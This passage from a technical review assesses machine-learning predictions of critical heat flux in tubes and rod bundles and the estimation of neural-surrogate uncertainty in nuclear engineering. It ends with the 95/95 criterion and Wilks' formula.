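Here q is the heat flux, G the mass flux, D the diameter, L the heated length, X the outlet quality and h the latent heat of vaporisation. Δh is the inlet subcooling, the heat needed to bring each kilogram of incoming water to boiling point. Anyone who has the other values can calculate q without predicting anything about boiling, so Le Corre and colleagues also withheld the inlet temperature and subcooling.

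### Results inside and outside the data

Le Corre, Delipei and colleagues (2025) presented the results of Phase I at an NRC workshop. Thirty-one institutions submitted 48 models. The list of entries has 32 neural networks, 15 tree-based models and one Gaussian process, although another slide gives the totals as 30 networks and 17 tree-based models. A tree-based model divides the inputs into boxes, predicts a constant value in each, and usually combines many such divisions.

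| Part of the blind set | Points | Best models compared with the lookup table |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the public range | about 310 | errors 2 to 3 times lower |
| Diameter above 16 mm | 219 | errors up to 2 times lower |
| Mass flux above 8,000 kg/m²s | 34 | no comparison possible |

On the public data, the best models had errors 3 to 5 times lower than the table's. Their advantage was smaller on new experiments, even inside the range, but still substantial. Most models had more adjustable parameters than there were measurements, yet the organisers saw no obvious overfitting.

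Tree-based models generally did better than networks on the public data and seemed to extrapolate better. Networks deteriorated most in the wide tubes. A likely reason is that a tree-based model's prediction stays constant beyond the last training point, while a network's can keep rising or falling. But a constant prediction can also be dangerous. The widest blind tube was 37.5 mm across. If the table's square-root rule still held there, a model that kept its 16 mm value would predict a critical heat flux 53% too high.

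The lookup table is also a weak baseline for wide tubes, because its diameter correction is meant only for 2 to 16 mm. There are only 34 points at high mass flux, so the best of the 48 models there may rank first partly by luck.

These results are preliminary. The final Phase I report is scheduled for the end of 2026, according to the OECD NEA's *Task Force on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* page.

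### Changing one input at a time

The benchmark also includes ten "slice" data sets. Each varies one input in 15 equal steps and keeps the others fixed, with two slices for each of diameter, length, pressure, mass flux and quality. Participants submit a curve of predictions, and the organisers check whether its shape makes physical sense.

The example network shows why this is useful. In the first slice, the tube is 6 m long, the pressure is 14.7 MPa, and only the diameter varies. The predictions are in kW/m².

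| Diameter | 2 mm | 5 mm | 8 mm | 11 mm | 15 mm | 16 mm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 1,258 | 796 | 629 | 537 | 459 | 445 |
| Example network | 658 | 305 | 450 | 377 | 484 | 439 |

The table's values fall smoothly because they come from a square-root formula, so their smoothness is not evidence that they are right. The network's values fall, rise, fall and rise again, for no obvious physical reason. At 5 mm the two predictions differ by a factor of 2.6, which cannot be seen from an overall error of 12.6%.

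The submitted models' curves mostly agreed for mass flux and quality where there were measurements, but agreed less for diameter. Where measurements were missing, the curves differed widely, even at points inside the overall range of the data. For unexplained reasons, some models' predictions stayed constant as length, pressure or mass flux changed.

### Heated length as a shortcut

Nearly all the models used heated length as an input, although under the specifications it should not be used without a good justification. In a long tube, the boiling crisis at the outlet should depend mainly on conditions near the outlet. Including heated length still improves predictions, and the heat-balance equation may explain why.

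In a dryout experiment at 6.9 MPa with an outlet quality of 0.5, the latent heat is about 1,510 kJ/kg, so X h is 755 kJ/kg. If the laboratory kept the inlet subcooling between 42 and 181 kJ/kg, the bracketed sum of X h and the subcooling must lie between 797 and 936 kJ/kg. Anyone who knows the length, diameter and mass flux can then calculate the heat flux to within about 8%, without any knowledge of boiling. A network trained on diameter, length, pressure, mass flux and quality can learn part of this relationship because laboratories tend to use a limited range of inlet subcooling.

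The choice of inputs strongly affects the test error. *Prediction of Critical Heat Flux in Rod Bundles* (Furlong, Salko et al., 2026) reports that an earlier model with inlet conditions among its inputs had a mean error of 2.9% on held-out tube tests. Later models, trained on the same database without inlet conditions, had mean errors of roughly 8 to 15%. The 2.9% figure depends on a heat balance that holds only in an isolated channel.

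The blind tests also used uniformly heated tubes, so the shortcut still worked in them. They show that a model can predict new tube experiments, but they are much weaker evidence that it can make accurate predictions for a reactor, where water moves between channels and the heating varies along each rod.

### Phase II and uneven heating

Phase II began in May 2026 and is meant to close some of this gap. Phase 2A covers annular channels, with 2,215 measurements from 16 sources, and tubes with uneven heating along their length. Phase 2B covers rod bundles. Participants will also have to estimate the uncertainty of each prediction, which *Learning Complex Physical Regimes via Coverage-oriented Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) already attempts for critical heat flux. OECD NEA planned to distribute draft specifications for Phase 2A in November 2026, and submissions are due in September 2027.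 Under the original timetable, rod-bundle submissions were due in August 2026.

Bourisaw, McCants and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation of Published Non-Uniform Axial Power Data*, assembled 1,539 tube tests for this phase, 888 of them with uneven heating. In preliminary calculations, the lookup table's root-mean-square error rose from about 20% with uniform heating to 36% with uneven heating, even with a correction for the heating profile. A network trained on the uniform tests predicted other uniform tests well but was much less accurate on the uneven ones. Its inputs did not describe the heating profile, so it could not distinguish two tubes that differed only in how they were heated along their length. Bourisaw and colleagues have since corrected the data but have not repeated these calculations.

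They also found that 187 of the 651 uniform tests definitely or possibly duplicate entries in the NRC database. A model trained on that database may therefore have been fitted to some of the results it is tested on. A separate file leaves out the definite and possible duplicates. For the same reason, they advise keeping closely matched records together when splitting the data.

### Correcting an old formula with a network

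Hybrid models start from an established formula or table and use a network to correct it:

CHF prediction = base prediction + network's estimate of the base model's error

The network learns from the differences between the base predictions and the measurements. If the base model is good, these differences are smaller and often simpler than the full behaviour of critical heat flux, so the network may need less data. Furlong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) cite an extreme case with only nine training points in *Deployment of Traditional and Hybrid Machine Learning for Critical Heat Flux Prediction*. A pure network had an error of 48.25%, while two hybrids stayed below 6.4%. But the hybrids were only slightly better than the formulas alone, so nearly all of their accuracy came from the formulas. The equation also doesn't force the correction to shrink to zero far from the training data.

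Furlong and colleagues installed such models in CTF, a program that simulates coolant flow in reactor cores, and tested them on 224 dryout experiments by Bennett that are not in the public database. The hybrids had much lower errors than the traditional formulas, and the pure network was competitive with them. The experiments tested only interpolation, since they all lay well inside the training region. They also resembled some of the training data, because the public database contains 198 earlier tests by Bennett at similar pressures, with the same maximum tube diameter and length. Experiments from a completely unfamiliar test rig would have provided stronger evidence.

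### From tubes to rod bundles

Reactor fuel consists of bundles of rods with water flowing between them. The water crosses from one gap to another, spacer grids disturb its flow, and neighbouring rods produce different amounts of heat. In *Assessment of Machine Learning–Based Critical Heat Flux Models*, Furlong, de Melo Monteiro and colleagues (2026) took models trained only on tubes and tested them on bundles without retraining.

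Their measurements came from a database that the Electric Power Research Institute published in 1982. They selected 4,935 tests of square bundles with three, four or five rods on a side. CTF failed to reach a solution in 72 cases, mostly at low flow, which left 4,863. The results are therefore less informative about low flow, where roughly a quarter of the simulations failed.

For each test, CTF calculated the conditions in every gap between the rods, using the measured power at which the boiling crisis occurred. Nine methods, six of which used neural networks, then predicted critical heat flux from these same conditions. "Local" models take diameter, pressure, mass flux and quality at the point of interest, and "semilocal" models also take heated length. The table gives median absolute errors, with the share of large errors in the last column.

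| Method | Tubes | Bundles | Bundle errors above 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 11.86% | 23.47% | 45.71% |
| Bowring formula | 32.51% | 36.89% | 64.57% |
| W-3 formula | not tested | 24.50% | 48.96% |
| Local network | 7.61% | 20.24% | 38.70% |
| Local hybrid, Bowring | 7.71% | 28.67% | 56.71% |
| Local hybrid, lookup table | 6.92% | 15.46% | 29.10% |
| Semilocal network | 5.43% | 18.33% | 31.96% |
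| Semilocal hybrid, Bowring | 5.54% | 20.55% | 41.29% |
| Semilocal hybrid, lookup table | 5.05% | 21.76% | 43.24% |

The semilocal hybrid with the lookup table performed best on tubes, so an engineer choosing a model by tube error would have picked it. Its median error was more than four times as high on bundles, where it ranked fifth among the six network-based models and only narrowly beat the table it was meant to correct. The local version was worse on tubes but had the lowest median error on bundles.

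Losing the heated-length shortcut would explain part of this reversal, but the evidence is mixed. If length were the main problem, semilocal models should do worst in bundles heated unevenly along the rods. Furlong and colleagues found that they generally did as well or better there. The semilocal hybrid with the lookup table had a median error of 23.06% with even heating and 18.15% with uneven heating. The two groups of tests may differ in other ways, so this comparison is not conclusive.

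Whether the local hybrid leads also depends on the error measure and the bundle. The semilocal network had a slightly lower mean error than the local hybrid over all bundles, 21.78% against 22.56%, and the lowest median error in the five-by-five bundles. Furlong and colleagues trained each model 20 times to measure how much its tube error varied, but they installed only one version of each in CTF, so nobody knows how much the bundle ranking would change with another random seed.

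All nine methods tended to underpredict critical heat flux, which is the safe direction. The local hybrid with the lookup table had the least bias, so it overpredicted more often than a method with the same scatter and a stronger low bias would. Its smaller bias would allow a reduced safety margin only if its scatter were also small, but 29% of its errors exceeded 25%.

The network also did not have to beat the methods that fuel designers would normally choose. According to the benchmark specifications, reactor design still needs formulas fitted to tests of the particular design over a limited range, and the NRC has a framework for judging such models. The lookup table, Bowring and W-3 are more general. The bundle study shows that a network can improve on these general methods outside its training data, but it does not show that the network is ready to replace a formula fitted to one fuel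 design.

### Measuring the distance from the training data

Before looking at the errors, Furlong and colleagues measured how closely the bundle conditions resembled the tube data. The simplest measure is min-max coverage, the share of cases in which every input lies between the lowest and highest training values. Coverage was 67.0%, and the other cases had larger equivalent diameters than any tube in the training data.

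Min-max coverage ignores combinations of inputs. If pressure and flow always rise together in the training data, a case with high pressure and low flow can be inside both ranges but far from any training point. The convex hull takes combinations into account because it is the smallest shape without dents that contains all the training points. Only 48.7% of the bundle cases were inside the hull for the local inputs, and 35.6% for the semilocal ones. Furlong and colleagues estimated the hull from a subset of the tube data, which can't give a larger hull than the full data, so the true coverage may be somewhat higher.

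Le Corre and colleagues used the same idea to grade the blind points in Phase I by how much extrapolation they required. They added each point to the public data and calculated how much the hull grew. A point that left the hull unchanged counted as interpolation, and the degree of extrapolation increased with the growth of the hull.

A hull can still contain large empty spaces. The third measure, nearest-neighbour distance, detects these by measuring how far each new case is from the closest training point. The inputs are first rescaled so that one unit equals one standard deviation of the tube data. For the local inputs, the median distance from a bundle case to the nearest tube test was 0.692, about 29 times the distance of 0.024 between neighbouring tube tests. Differences in diameter accounted for 48% of the average squared distance.

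None of these measures estimates error. The semilocal inputs had less hull coverage and greater distances than the local ones, yet the semilocal network was more accurate on bundles. The measures also treat each input as a plain number, even though the diameter is the width of the pipe in a tube and an equivalent value calculated from the space between the rods in a bundle. A tube and a gap between rods can therefore have the same diameter value but quite different flows.

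### An assumption about mixing

CTF calculated the conditions at the point where boiling failed, which the bundle test did not measure. The results depend strongly on the amount of turbulent mixing between neighbouring gaps. More mixing brings cooler water into the hottest gap and generally raises the predicted critical heat flux.

Furlong and colleagues simulated one bundle five times, changing only the mixing coefficient. The DNBR at the critical location varied by more than 45%, which is larger than the difference between the median errors of any two methods in the table.

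The database's publishers recommend a coefficient of 0.02, which they chose to minimise the errors of their own critical heat flux formula. Such a coefficient can compensate for faults in that formula and may put other methods at a disadvantage. Furlong and colleagues instead used an independent mixing formula based on experiments, though they don't claim its values are correct for every bundle.

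Giving all nine methods the same calculated flow makes the comparison fairer, but an error in that flow can still make a worse method look better. Suppose the measured critical heat flux is 1,000 kW/m² and a mixing error lowers every prediction by 15%. A method that would be exactly right with the correct flow predicts 850 kW/m², while one that would be 15% too high predicts about 978 kW/m² and appears much more accurate. The low bias shared by all nine methods could come from such an error, from the methods themselves or from both, and the measurements are not enough to determine which.

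The earlier study, *Prediction of Critical Heat Flux in Rod Bundles*, used a coefficient of 0.0044 that other researchers had optimised for the bundle being tested. It reported a mean error of 1.30% over eight tests for the local hybrid with the lookup table, but positive and negative errors partly cancel in that average. The mean absolute error, calculated from the eight published results, is 6.4%. This is still well below the 21.3% for the lookup table alone, but six of the eight predictions were too high, which is the unsafe direction. Eight tests of closely related bundles with a specially chosen coefficient are also much weaker evidence than the thousands of tests in the later study.

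### Checking both the network and its code

Critical heat flux networks learn directly from measurements. When a network instead replaces a simulation code, a physical test can check the network and the code together. An earlier study did this for spent nuclear fuel, which continues to produce decay heat as its radioactive atoms break down. Operators need to know how much heat it produces to store it safely.

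*Fast Uncertainty Quantification of Spent Nuclear Fuel with Neural Networks* (Albà, Adelmann and colleagues, 2023) describes a network trained on simulations by CASMO5, a code that models how the composition of fuel changes in a reactor. The network predicts decay heat and the amounts of various radioactive substances from five inputs, including the initial enrichment and the total energy produced. One prediction takes half a millisecond, while one of the paper's simplified CASMO5 runs takes about a minute.

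They compared the network with CASMO5 and with 43 measurements of decay heat, made on 34 fuel assemblies from two Swedish reactors. With all three values for the same assembly, engineers can separate the surrogate error S − C from the combined error of the code and the measurement. For example, if the measured heat is 1,000 watts, CASMO5 gives 1,009 and the network gives 1,004, the network is closer to the measurement only because its error of −5 watts relative to CASMO5 partly cancels CASMO5's difference of +9 watts from the measurement. Comparing the network with the measurement alone would make it look more accurate than it is.

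The network agreed very well with CASMO5. An earlier study, which used a different version of the nuclear data, had found that CASMO5 itself overestimated the measured decay heat by 0.9% on average. All the network's training simulations used one type of assembly with a 15-by-15 arrangement of rods, but 20 of the 43 measurements came from assemblies with a 17-by-17 arrangement, so the comparison also tested the network on an unfamiliar design.

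The measurements covered a much narrower range than the training simulations. The measured fuel had an initial enrichment of 2.1 to 3.4%, while the simulations covered 1.5 to 5.5%. The gap is even larger for cooling time, because the assemblies had cooled for 13 to 23 years when researchers measured them, but the network predicts decay heat for up to 1,000 years. For most of that period, engineers can compare its predictions only with CASMO5.

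## Uncertainty estimates produced by the model itself

An ordinary neural network predicts one number for each input without estimating how wrong that number may be. An error estimate would be especially useful where measurements are missing, as they are for most of the thousand years of decay heat in the last example. Several methods provide this estimate as a standard deviation for each prediction. Engineers can then check on test data whether the errors are as large as the standard deviations imply.

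*Uncertainty Quantification for Data-Driven Machine Learning Models in Nuclear Engineering Applications* (Wu, Moloko and colleagues, 2025) lists five sources of error in a trained model: noisy data, gaps in the data, extrapolation, an unsuitable architecture and the randomness of training. These sources are hard to separate, so most methods estimate their combined effect. The paper also reports that most nuclear studies using surrogates to propagate input uncertainty ignore the surrogate's own uncertainty, in effect assuming that S − C is zero.

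### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process compares each new input with all the training inputs. A kernel function k specifies how strongly the outputs at two inputs should be correlated. A common choice decreases smoothly with distance:

k(x, x′) = s² exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2ℓ²)

Here s is the typical size of the output's variation and ℓ is the distance over which outputs stay similar. Let K hold the kernel values between all pairs of training inputs, k* those between the new input and the training inputs, y the training outputs (with their average subtracted), and σₙ² the variance of the noise in the data. The predictive mean and variance are then

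μ(x) = k*ᵀ (K + σₙ²I)⁻¹ y

σ²(x) = s² − k*ᵀ (K + σₙ²I)⁻¹ k*

The variance σ²(x) is epistemic and shrinks near training points. The noise σₙ² is aleatory, and analysts add it to σ²(x) when they predict a new measurement.

With a single noise-free training point, the standard deviation at distance d from that point is s√(1 − exp(−d²/ℓ²)). If s is 50 °C, the standard deviation is 0 at the training point, about 40 °C at a distance of ℓ and almost 50 °C at 2ℓ. It never exceeds s, however far away the new input is.

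The computing time grows with the cube of the number of training points, so ten times as much data takes about a thousand times as long. *Quality measures for the evaluation of machine learning architectures* (Guth, Mojahed and Sapsis, 2024) puts the practical limits without approximations at roughly 1,000 training samples and five inputs.

### Networks that output a variance

A network can have two outputs, a mean μ(x) and a variance σ²(x). Engineers train both by minimising

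L = (1/N) Σ [½ ln σ²(xᵢ) + (yᵢ − μ(xᵢ))² / 2σ²(xᵢ)]

The logarithm penalises large variances, and the fraction penalises errors that are large compared with the predicted variance. For an error of 30, their sum is smallest when σ is also 30. Individual errors are mostly unpredictable, so the network learns their typical size for similar inputs.

Adding a variance output to a network requires almost no extra computation in training. The method treats all the scatter in the data as aleatory, which makes sense for noisy measurements. A deterministic simulation code has no such noise, so the variance output can only describe the network's own misfit. Guth and colleagues advise against using a variance output for noise-free data because it makes training numerically difficult.

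### Comparing several predictions

Bayesian networks, Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles all estimate epistemic uncertainty from the disagreement among M predictions for the same input. If prediction m has mean μₘ and variance σₘ², the combined mean and variance are

μ̄ = (1/M) Σ μₘ

σ² = (1/M) Σ σₘ² + (1/M) Σ (μₘ − μ̄)²

The first term of the variance is aleatory and the second is epistemic. If the networks have no variance output, only the second term remains.

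In a Bayesian neural network, each weight has a probability distribution instead of a single value. Training starts from an assumed distribution and updates it with the data. The exact update requires too much computation, so engineers usually fit a simpler distribution, a technique called variational inference. They then draw many sets of weights from the fitted distribution and make a prediction with each set.

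Dropout randomly switches off neurons during training to reduce overfitting. Monte Carlo dropout also does this during prediction, so repeated runs on the same input give different answers, and their spread is used to estimate the uncertainty. The dropout rate strongly affects this estimate. For a surrogate of wave loads on a ship, Guth and colleagues found that a rate of 25% gave too little uncertainty, 75% gave too much and 50% worked well.

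A deep ensemble is a set of networks trained separately from different random starting weights and, optionally, on different data. *Uncertainty-guided active learning for surrogate prediction of stream-finishing wear fields* (2026) gave each network a random 80% of the training set and found no benefit beyond 12 networks.

| Method | Epistemic uncertainty | Aleatory uncertainty | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
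| Gaussian process | Distance from training points | Fitted noise term | Time grows as the cube of the data |
| Variance output | None | Second output | About one ordinary network |
| Bayesian network | Spread over sampled weights | Only with a noise term | About twice the parameters, difficult training, often 100 or more evaluations |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Spread over random switch-offs | Only with a variance output | One training, many evaluations |
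| Deep ensemble | Spread over members | Only with a variance output | M trainings, M evaluations |

### An ensemble of five

Suppose five networks, trained on measurements, predict critical heat fluxes of 970, 990, 1,000, 1,010 and 1,030 kW/m² for the same conditions. Their variance outputs are 1,900, 2,000, 2,100, 2,200 and 2,300 (kW/m²)².

The mean prediction is 1,000 kW/m². The average of the five variances is 2,100, so the noise has a standard deviation of about 46 kW/m². The predictions differ from their mean by −30, −10, 0, 10 and 30, so the epistemic variance is (900 + 100 + 0 + 100 + 900)/5 = 400, or a standard deviation of 20 kW/m². The total variance is 2,500 and the total standard deviation is 50 kW/m². If the errors are normally distributed, the 95% interval is 1,000 ± 98 kW/m².

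Five networks give only a rough estimate of the spread. Dividing by M − 1 instead of M, as is usual for a small sample, raises the estimate from 20 to 22 kW/m². Even then, a 95% confidence interval for the spread of a very large ensemble runs from about 13 to 64 kW/m².

### Checking the stated uncertainty

Coverage is the simplest check, but it can be good on average and still poor in some regions. For example, if the intervals contain every true value in the easiest 90% of cases but only half of them in the remaining 10%, overall coverage is 95%.

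A calibration curve checks a model's stated uncertainties at every probability level. Engineers divide each error by its stated standard deviation, z = (y − μ)/σ, and compare the distribution of z with a standard normal distribution. The miscalibration area is the area between the resulting curve and the ideal diagonal, and it is zero for perfect calibration. The standard deviation of z should be 1. A higher value means the stated uncertainties are too small (overconfidence).

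Sharpness measures how narrow the intervals are. It is useful for comparing models with adequate coverage, since any model can produce narrow intervals that miss the true value.

The correlation between stated uncertainty and actual error shows how well the uncertainty separates difficult cases from easy ones. It does not show whether the uncertainties are the right size, because dividing them all by ten leaves the correlation unchanged. *Systematic selection of surrogate models for nonequilibrium chemistry* (2026) computed this correlation for five-member ensembles. It was above 0.5 for all the fully connected designs and below 0.5 for designs that first compress the chemical state, where the ensemble members tended to agree more closely. Even perfect uncertainties would not give a correlation of 1, because a case with high uncertainty can still have a small error by chance.

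### A known function and a research reactor

Wu and colleagues first compared the methods on an invented function whose correct uncertainty they knew. The standard deviation of the noise rose from 0.1 at each end of the range to 1.0 in the middle. The deep ensemble followed this change closely and the Bayesian network adapted slightly, while dropout and the Gaussian process gave uncertainty bands of almost constant width. The Gaussian process could not have done better, because they had set it up to assume constant noise. The test shows how well each method learned the noise, but not how it behaves far from the data.

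Their second test used neutron measurements from SAFARI-1, a South African research reactor, with a statistical error of about 7%. The ensemble gave the narrowest intervals and dropout the widest, with the Bayesian network in between. Wu and colleagues suggest that the ensemble may underestimate the uncertainty and dropout may overestimate it. They compare widths but give no coverage figures, so readers cannot tell from this test which intervals were the right size.

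### Two studies of critical heat flux

*Physics-Based Hybrid Machine Learning for Critical Heat Flux Prediction with Uncertainty Quantification* (Furlong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses dryout data from the public tube database to compare a 20-network ensemble, a Bayesian neural network and a deep Gaussian process, which stacks Gaussian processes in layers. The table shows the versions that correct the Biasi formula, trained on 7,350 points. If errors are normally distributed and the stated standard deviations are right, the mean absolute error should be about 0.8 times the mean standard deviation. The fourth column applies this rule.

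| Method | Mean absolute error | Mean stated standard deviation | Error implied by that deviation | Miscalibration area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 1.85% | 1.30% | 1.04% | 0.077 |
| Bayesian network | 2.80% | 3.90% | 3.11% | 0.023 |
| Deep Gaussian process | 4.20% | 1.79% | 1.43% | 0.156 |

The ensemble was the most accurate and the Bayesian network the best calibrated. Furlong and colleagues prefer the ensemble and consider it well calibrated, but its errors were about 1.8 times as large as its stated uncertainties imply. If the errors are normally distributed and this factor is the same everywhere, its 95% intervals would contain only about 73% of the measurements. A likely reason for the underestimate is that the ensemble's members had no variance output, so the spread of their predictions left out the measurement noise, whereas the Bayesian network had a noise term.

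The ensemble did worse with only nine training points. Its mean error was 6.1%, but its mean estimated standard deviation was 1.9%. All 20 members start from the same Biasi formula, and with so little data they probably changed it in similar ways and kept many of the formula's errors.

*Learning Complex Physical Regimes via Coverage-oriented Uncertainty Quantification*, by Cazzola and colleagues at the French research organisation CEA, tried to train three types of network to give the right coverage. The first had a variance output. The second predicted a lower and an upper bound directly, and was penalised during training for wide intervals and for coverage below 95%. The third was a Bayesian network with a variance output. The error in the table is the root-mean-square percentage error, and the widths are averages on each side of the prediction.

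| Method | Error | Interval width | Test coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance output | 10.8% | ±20.8% | 97.2% |
| Variance output, only the last layer retrained | 10.3% | ±39.6% | 99.2% |
| Direct bounds | 10.1% | −19.2%, +28.7% | 96.0% |
| Bayesian, with variance output | 11.1% | ±17.5% | 95.6% |

The network with direct bounds had the lowest error, and the Bayesian one had the narrowest intervals and the coverage closest to 95%. With roughly 2,300 test points, coverage has a standard error of about half a percentage point, so the difference between 95.6% and 96.0% could be due to chance. The plain variance output did best on a single score that combines calibration and sharpness, but that score is weaker evidence than the test coverage because it covers the whole data set, including the training data. Another version of the direct-bounds network gave an upper bound below its own prediction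 in 2.6% of cases.

All the methods gave wider relative intervals at outlet qualities between about 0.25 and 0.5, where the boiling crisis changes from departure from nucleate boiling to dryout. This is physically reasonable, even though the networks were given no labels for the two regimes.

The Bayesian network's estimated uncertainty was 8.6% aleatory and 2.2% from the model, for a combined 8.9%. Cazzola and colleagues conclude that the variability is intrinsic to the physics. This conclusion is too strong, because the aleatory term includes all variation that the network's five inputs don't account for, such as differences between laboratories. The test points came from the same sources as the training data, so the 2.2% does not apply to extrapolation.

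Changing the inputs can change the aleatory term. Abulawi, Lim and colleagues report in *Critical Heat Flux Prediction and Uncertainty Quantification* that aleatory and epistemic uncertainty both fell when they gave an ensemble extra inputs, including inlet subcooling. Their network already used outlet quality, and the heat-balance equation relates outlet quality and inlet subcooling to heat flux, which probably explains much of the improvement.

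### Adding uncertainty to a finished network

Reactor codes use cross sections, which express how likely neutrons are to react with each type of nucleus. Strong absorption at certain energies leaves fewer neutrons inside the fuel and lowers the effective cross section, an effect called self-shielding. In *Reliable Uncertainty Estimation for Machine-Learned Multigroup Cross Sections Without Retraining*, Nichols, Mascolino and Osborne (2026) started with five networks that predict 2,880 self-shielding ratios from the amounts of 90 nuclides. The networks' mean errors ranged from 0.125% to 0.987%.

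They left these networks unchanged and trained two small networks for each. One predicts the original network's error δ, and the other predicts the statistical noise σ in the Monte Carlo simulations that supplied the data. The expected squared difference between prediction and simulation is δ² + σ².

Where δ was larger than the noise, z had a standard deviation of 1.02 to 1.08, close to the ideal value of 1. Where the noise was larger, the standard deviation ranged from 0.93 for the least accurate network to 0.43 for the most accurate, so the stated uncertainties were up to about 2.3 times as large as they should have been. Nichols and colleagues attribute this to the simulation software, which overstates the noise by treating two correlated quantities as independent. For the most accurate network, only 4.6% of predictions were in the well-calibrated group, where δ was larger than the noise.

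They then used δ and σ to adjust the widths of intervals from conformal prediction, which uses errors on a calibration sample to guarantee average coverage. At a 99% coverage target, when they calibrated separately for different strengths of self-shielding, the average width fell by 58% for the least accurate network and 50% for the most accurate. When they calibrated separately for each of the 2,880 outputs, it fell by only 7% and 3%, because those intervals were already much narrower.

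With calibration by self-shielding strength, the largest error fell from 18.3 to 2.6 times the interval's half-width for the least accurate network, but rose slightly, from 83.0 to 85.9 times, for the most accurate one. Nichols and colleagues leave open whether the method works for fuel compositions unlike those in the training data.

### Why the rankings disagree

No single method performed best across the nuclear studies. Ensembles did best on Wu and colleagues' invented function and had the lowest errors in the hybrid study, while Bayesian networks had the best calibration or coverage in both studies of critical heat flux. The cross-section study compared versions of its own method rather than ensembles or Bayesian networks.

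Results from other fields add to the disagreement. Guth and colleagues found that a Bayesian network and a plain ensemble underestimated their errors on the ship loads, while the Gaussian process was well calibrated, as were ensembles and dropout networks with a variance output. They recommend Gaussian processes for problems with few effective dimensions and dropout for the rest, although dropout had inconsistent coverage in the fuel-tank study.

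Part of the explanation is that the studies did not give every method a way to represent noise. The ship data were noisy, and adding a variance output corrected the ensemble. This does not explain the poor result of the Bayesian network, which already had a noise term but was difficult to train. Settings such as the dropout rate can matter as much as the choice of method, so engineers need to test the calibration of the particular network they plan to use.

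### Members that share an error

The main objection to ensembles is that their members can agree and all be wrong. Suppose member m predicts C(x) + b(x) + dₘ(x), where C is the correct value, b is an error that all members share, and dₘ varies between members with an average of zero. As members are added, the ensemble's mean approaches C + b and its spread gives a better estimate of the variation in dₘ, but the spread still does not measure b.

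All ensemble members have the same architecture and learned from the same limited examples, so they can share a large error far from the training data. If the true value in the five-network example were 700 kW/m², the interval would still be 902 to 1,098 kW/m². *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026) points out that neither an ensemble nor dropout explicitly compares a new input with the training inputs. Engineers therefore have to test whether disagreement grows in unfamiliar regions.

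A surrogate for car-bumper crashes shows that the problem can also occur on ordinary test cases. *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026) describes ten networks, nine of which had low and almost identical test errors (2.45% to 2.50%). On five held-out simulations, the nominal 95% bands contained only 42.2% of the true values on average, and 5% in the worst simulation. In three of the simulations, the tenth, less accurate network widened the bands and raised coverage to 65–67%. The networks' agreement mainly showed that their random starting weights made little difference.

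### Recalibration, fallback and distance

Engineers can correct the scale of these estimates by multiplying every stated standard deviation by a factor that gives the right coverage on a separate calibration set. *NeuroForge* (2026) did this for an airflow surrogate. A five-member ensemble needed a factor of about 2.3, compared with 1.64 for correctly scaled normal errors at 90% coverage. Dropout needed a factor of about 1.6 billion because its predictions hardly varied between repeated runs on the same input. After scaling, both methods reached the target coverage of about 90%, but only the ensemble's intervals adapted to the input, while the dropout intervals had nearly the same width everywhere.

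Recalibration works for new cases that resemble the calibration set. In the crash study, a single factor that corrects average coverage could still be far too small for the simulation with 5% coverage. For inputs outside the calibration data, engineers have no errors to base a factor on.

Engineers can also use disagreement among networks to decide when to run the original solver. *Continually learning neural-operator surrogate for three-dimensional airborne electromagnetic Bayesian inversion* (2026), a study of underground surveys from aircraft, measures the disagreement among five networks and runs the original solver when it exceeds the 95th percentile for familiar validation cases. About 5% of familiar cases therefore go to the solver unnecessarily, which adds a modest amount of computation. The check misses unfamiliar cases on which all five networks agree.

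Gaussian processes address the objection more directly because their variance depends on distance from the training inputs and, once the kernel's parameters are set, not on the training outputs. The stated uncertainty therefore rises in a region without data even if the predictions there look smooth. However, it rises only as far as the prior standard deviation s, which is fitted to the training data. If a new kind of boiling begins outside the range of those data, the true error can be much larger than s.

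Distance from the training data also depends on which inputs the engineers include. A Gaussian process trained on tubes would give a small uncertainty for a gap between fuel rods if the input values were the same, even though the flow there is different.

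## Statistical guarantees from a calibration sample

The uncertainty estimates in the last section depend on assumptions, such as normally distributed errors or a suitable kernel. Engineers can avoid most of these by testing the finished network on fresh cases, called a calibration sample, and sorting its errors by size. They can then work out from an error's position in that list how often future errors are likely to be smaller, whatever the shape of the error distribution. Nuclear engineers have long used the same idea to bound the outputs of simulation codes.

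### The 95/95 criterion

In best-estimate-plus-uncertainty analysis, the analyst draws the uncertain inputs of an accident at random from plausible distributions and runs a realistic code for each draw, so the peak cladding temperature Y varies from run to run. Let U be an upper bound calculated from those runs. The 95/95 criterion requires

P_sample[ P(Y ≤ U) ≥ 0.95 ] ≥ 0.95

The inner probability is the share of possible outcomes that the bound U covers. The outer probability accounts for the random sampling of runs, because another set would have given a different U. The analysis passes if U is below the regulatory limit.

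Mendizábal Sanz (2024), in *Basis of Best-Estimate Plus Uncertainties (BEPU) Methodologies in Deterministic Safety Analysis*, contrasts this with a criterion that averages over the possible samples:

E_sample[ P(Y ≤ U) ] ≥ 0.95

Suppose half of all possible samples give a bound that covers 99% of outcomes, and the other half give one that covers 91%. The average coverage is 95%, which meets the averaged criterion but not the nested 95/95 criterion, because only half of the samples reach 95% coverage. Mendizábal Sanz, who works for Spain's nuclear regulator, prefers the nested form for licensing because it is generally stricter.

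### Wilks' formula

Let q be the true 95th percentile of the code's output, which nobody knows. If the analyst runs the code n times at independently drawn inputs, each result has a 95% chance of falling below q. All n fall below it with probability 0.95ⁿ. Otherwise at least one result is above q, so the largest result is too, and it then bounds at least 95% of outcomes. The largest result therefore satisfies the 95/95 criterion if

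1 − 0.95ⁿ ≥ 0.95

The left side is 94.9% with 58 runs and 95.2% with 59, so the analyst needs 59 runs. This number does not depend on how many inputs are uncertain or on the shape of the output distribution.

The American statistician Samuel Wilks published the method in 1941 for quality control in manufacturing. It later displaced surrogates in some reactor studies. Mendizábal Sanz recounts that the first best-estimate-plus-uncertainty method, from 1989, propagated uncertainties through a fast approximation of the code. The German company GRS instead applied Wilks' formula to runs of the original code, and most later methods did the same. *Wilks’ formula applied to computational tools* attributes the method's popularity to its simplicity and its fit with existing regulation. An analyst who needs only a 95/95 bound for one plant, and can run the original code 59 times, may not need a surrogate.

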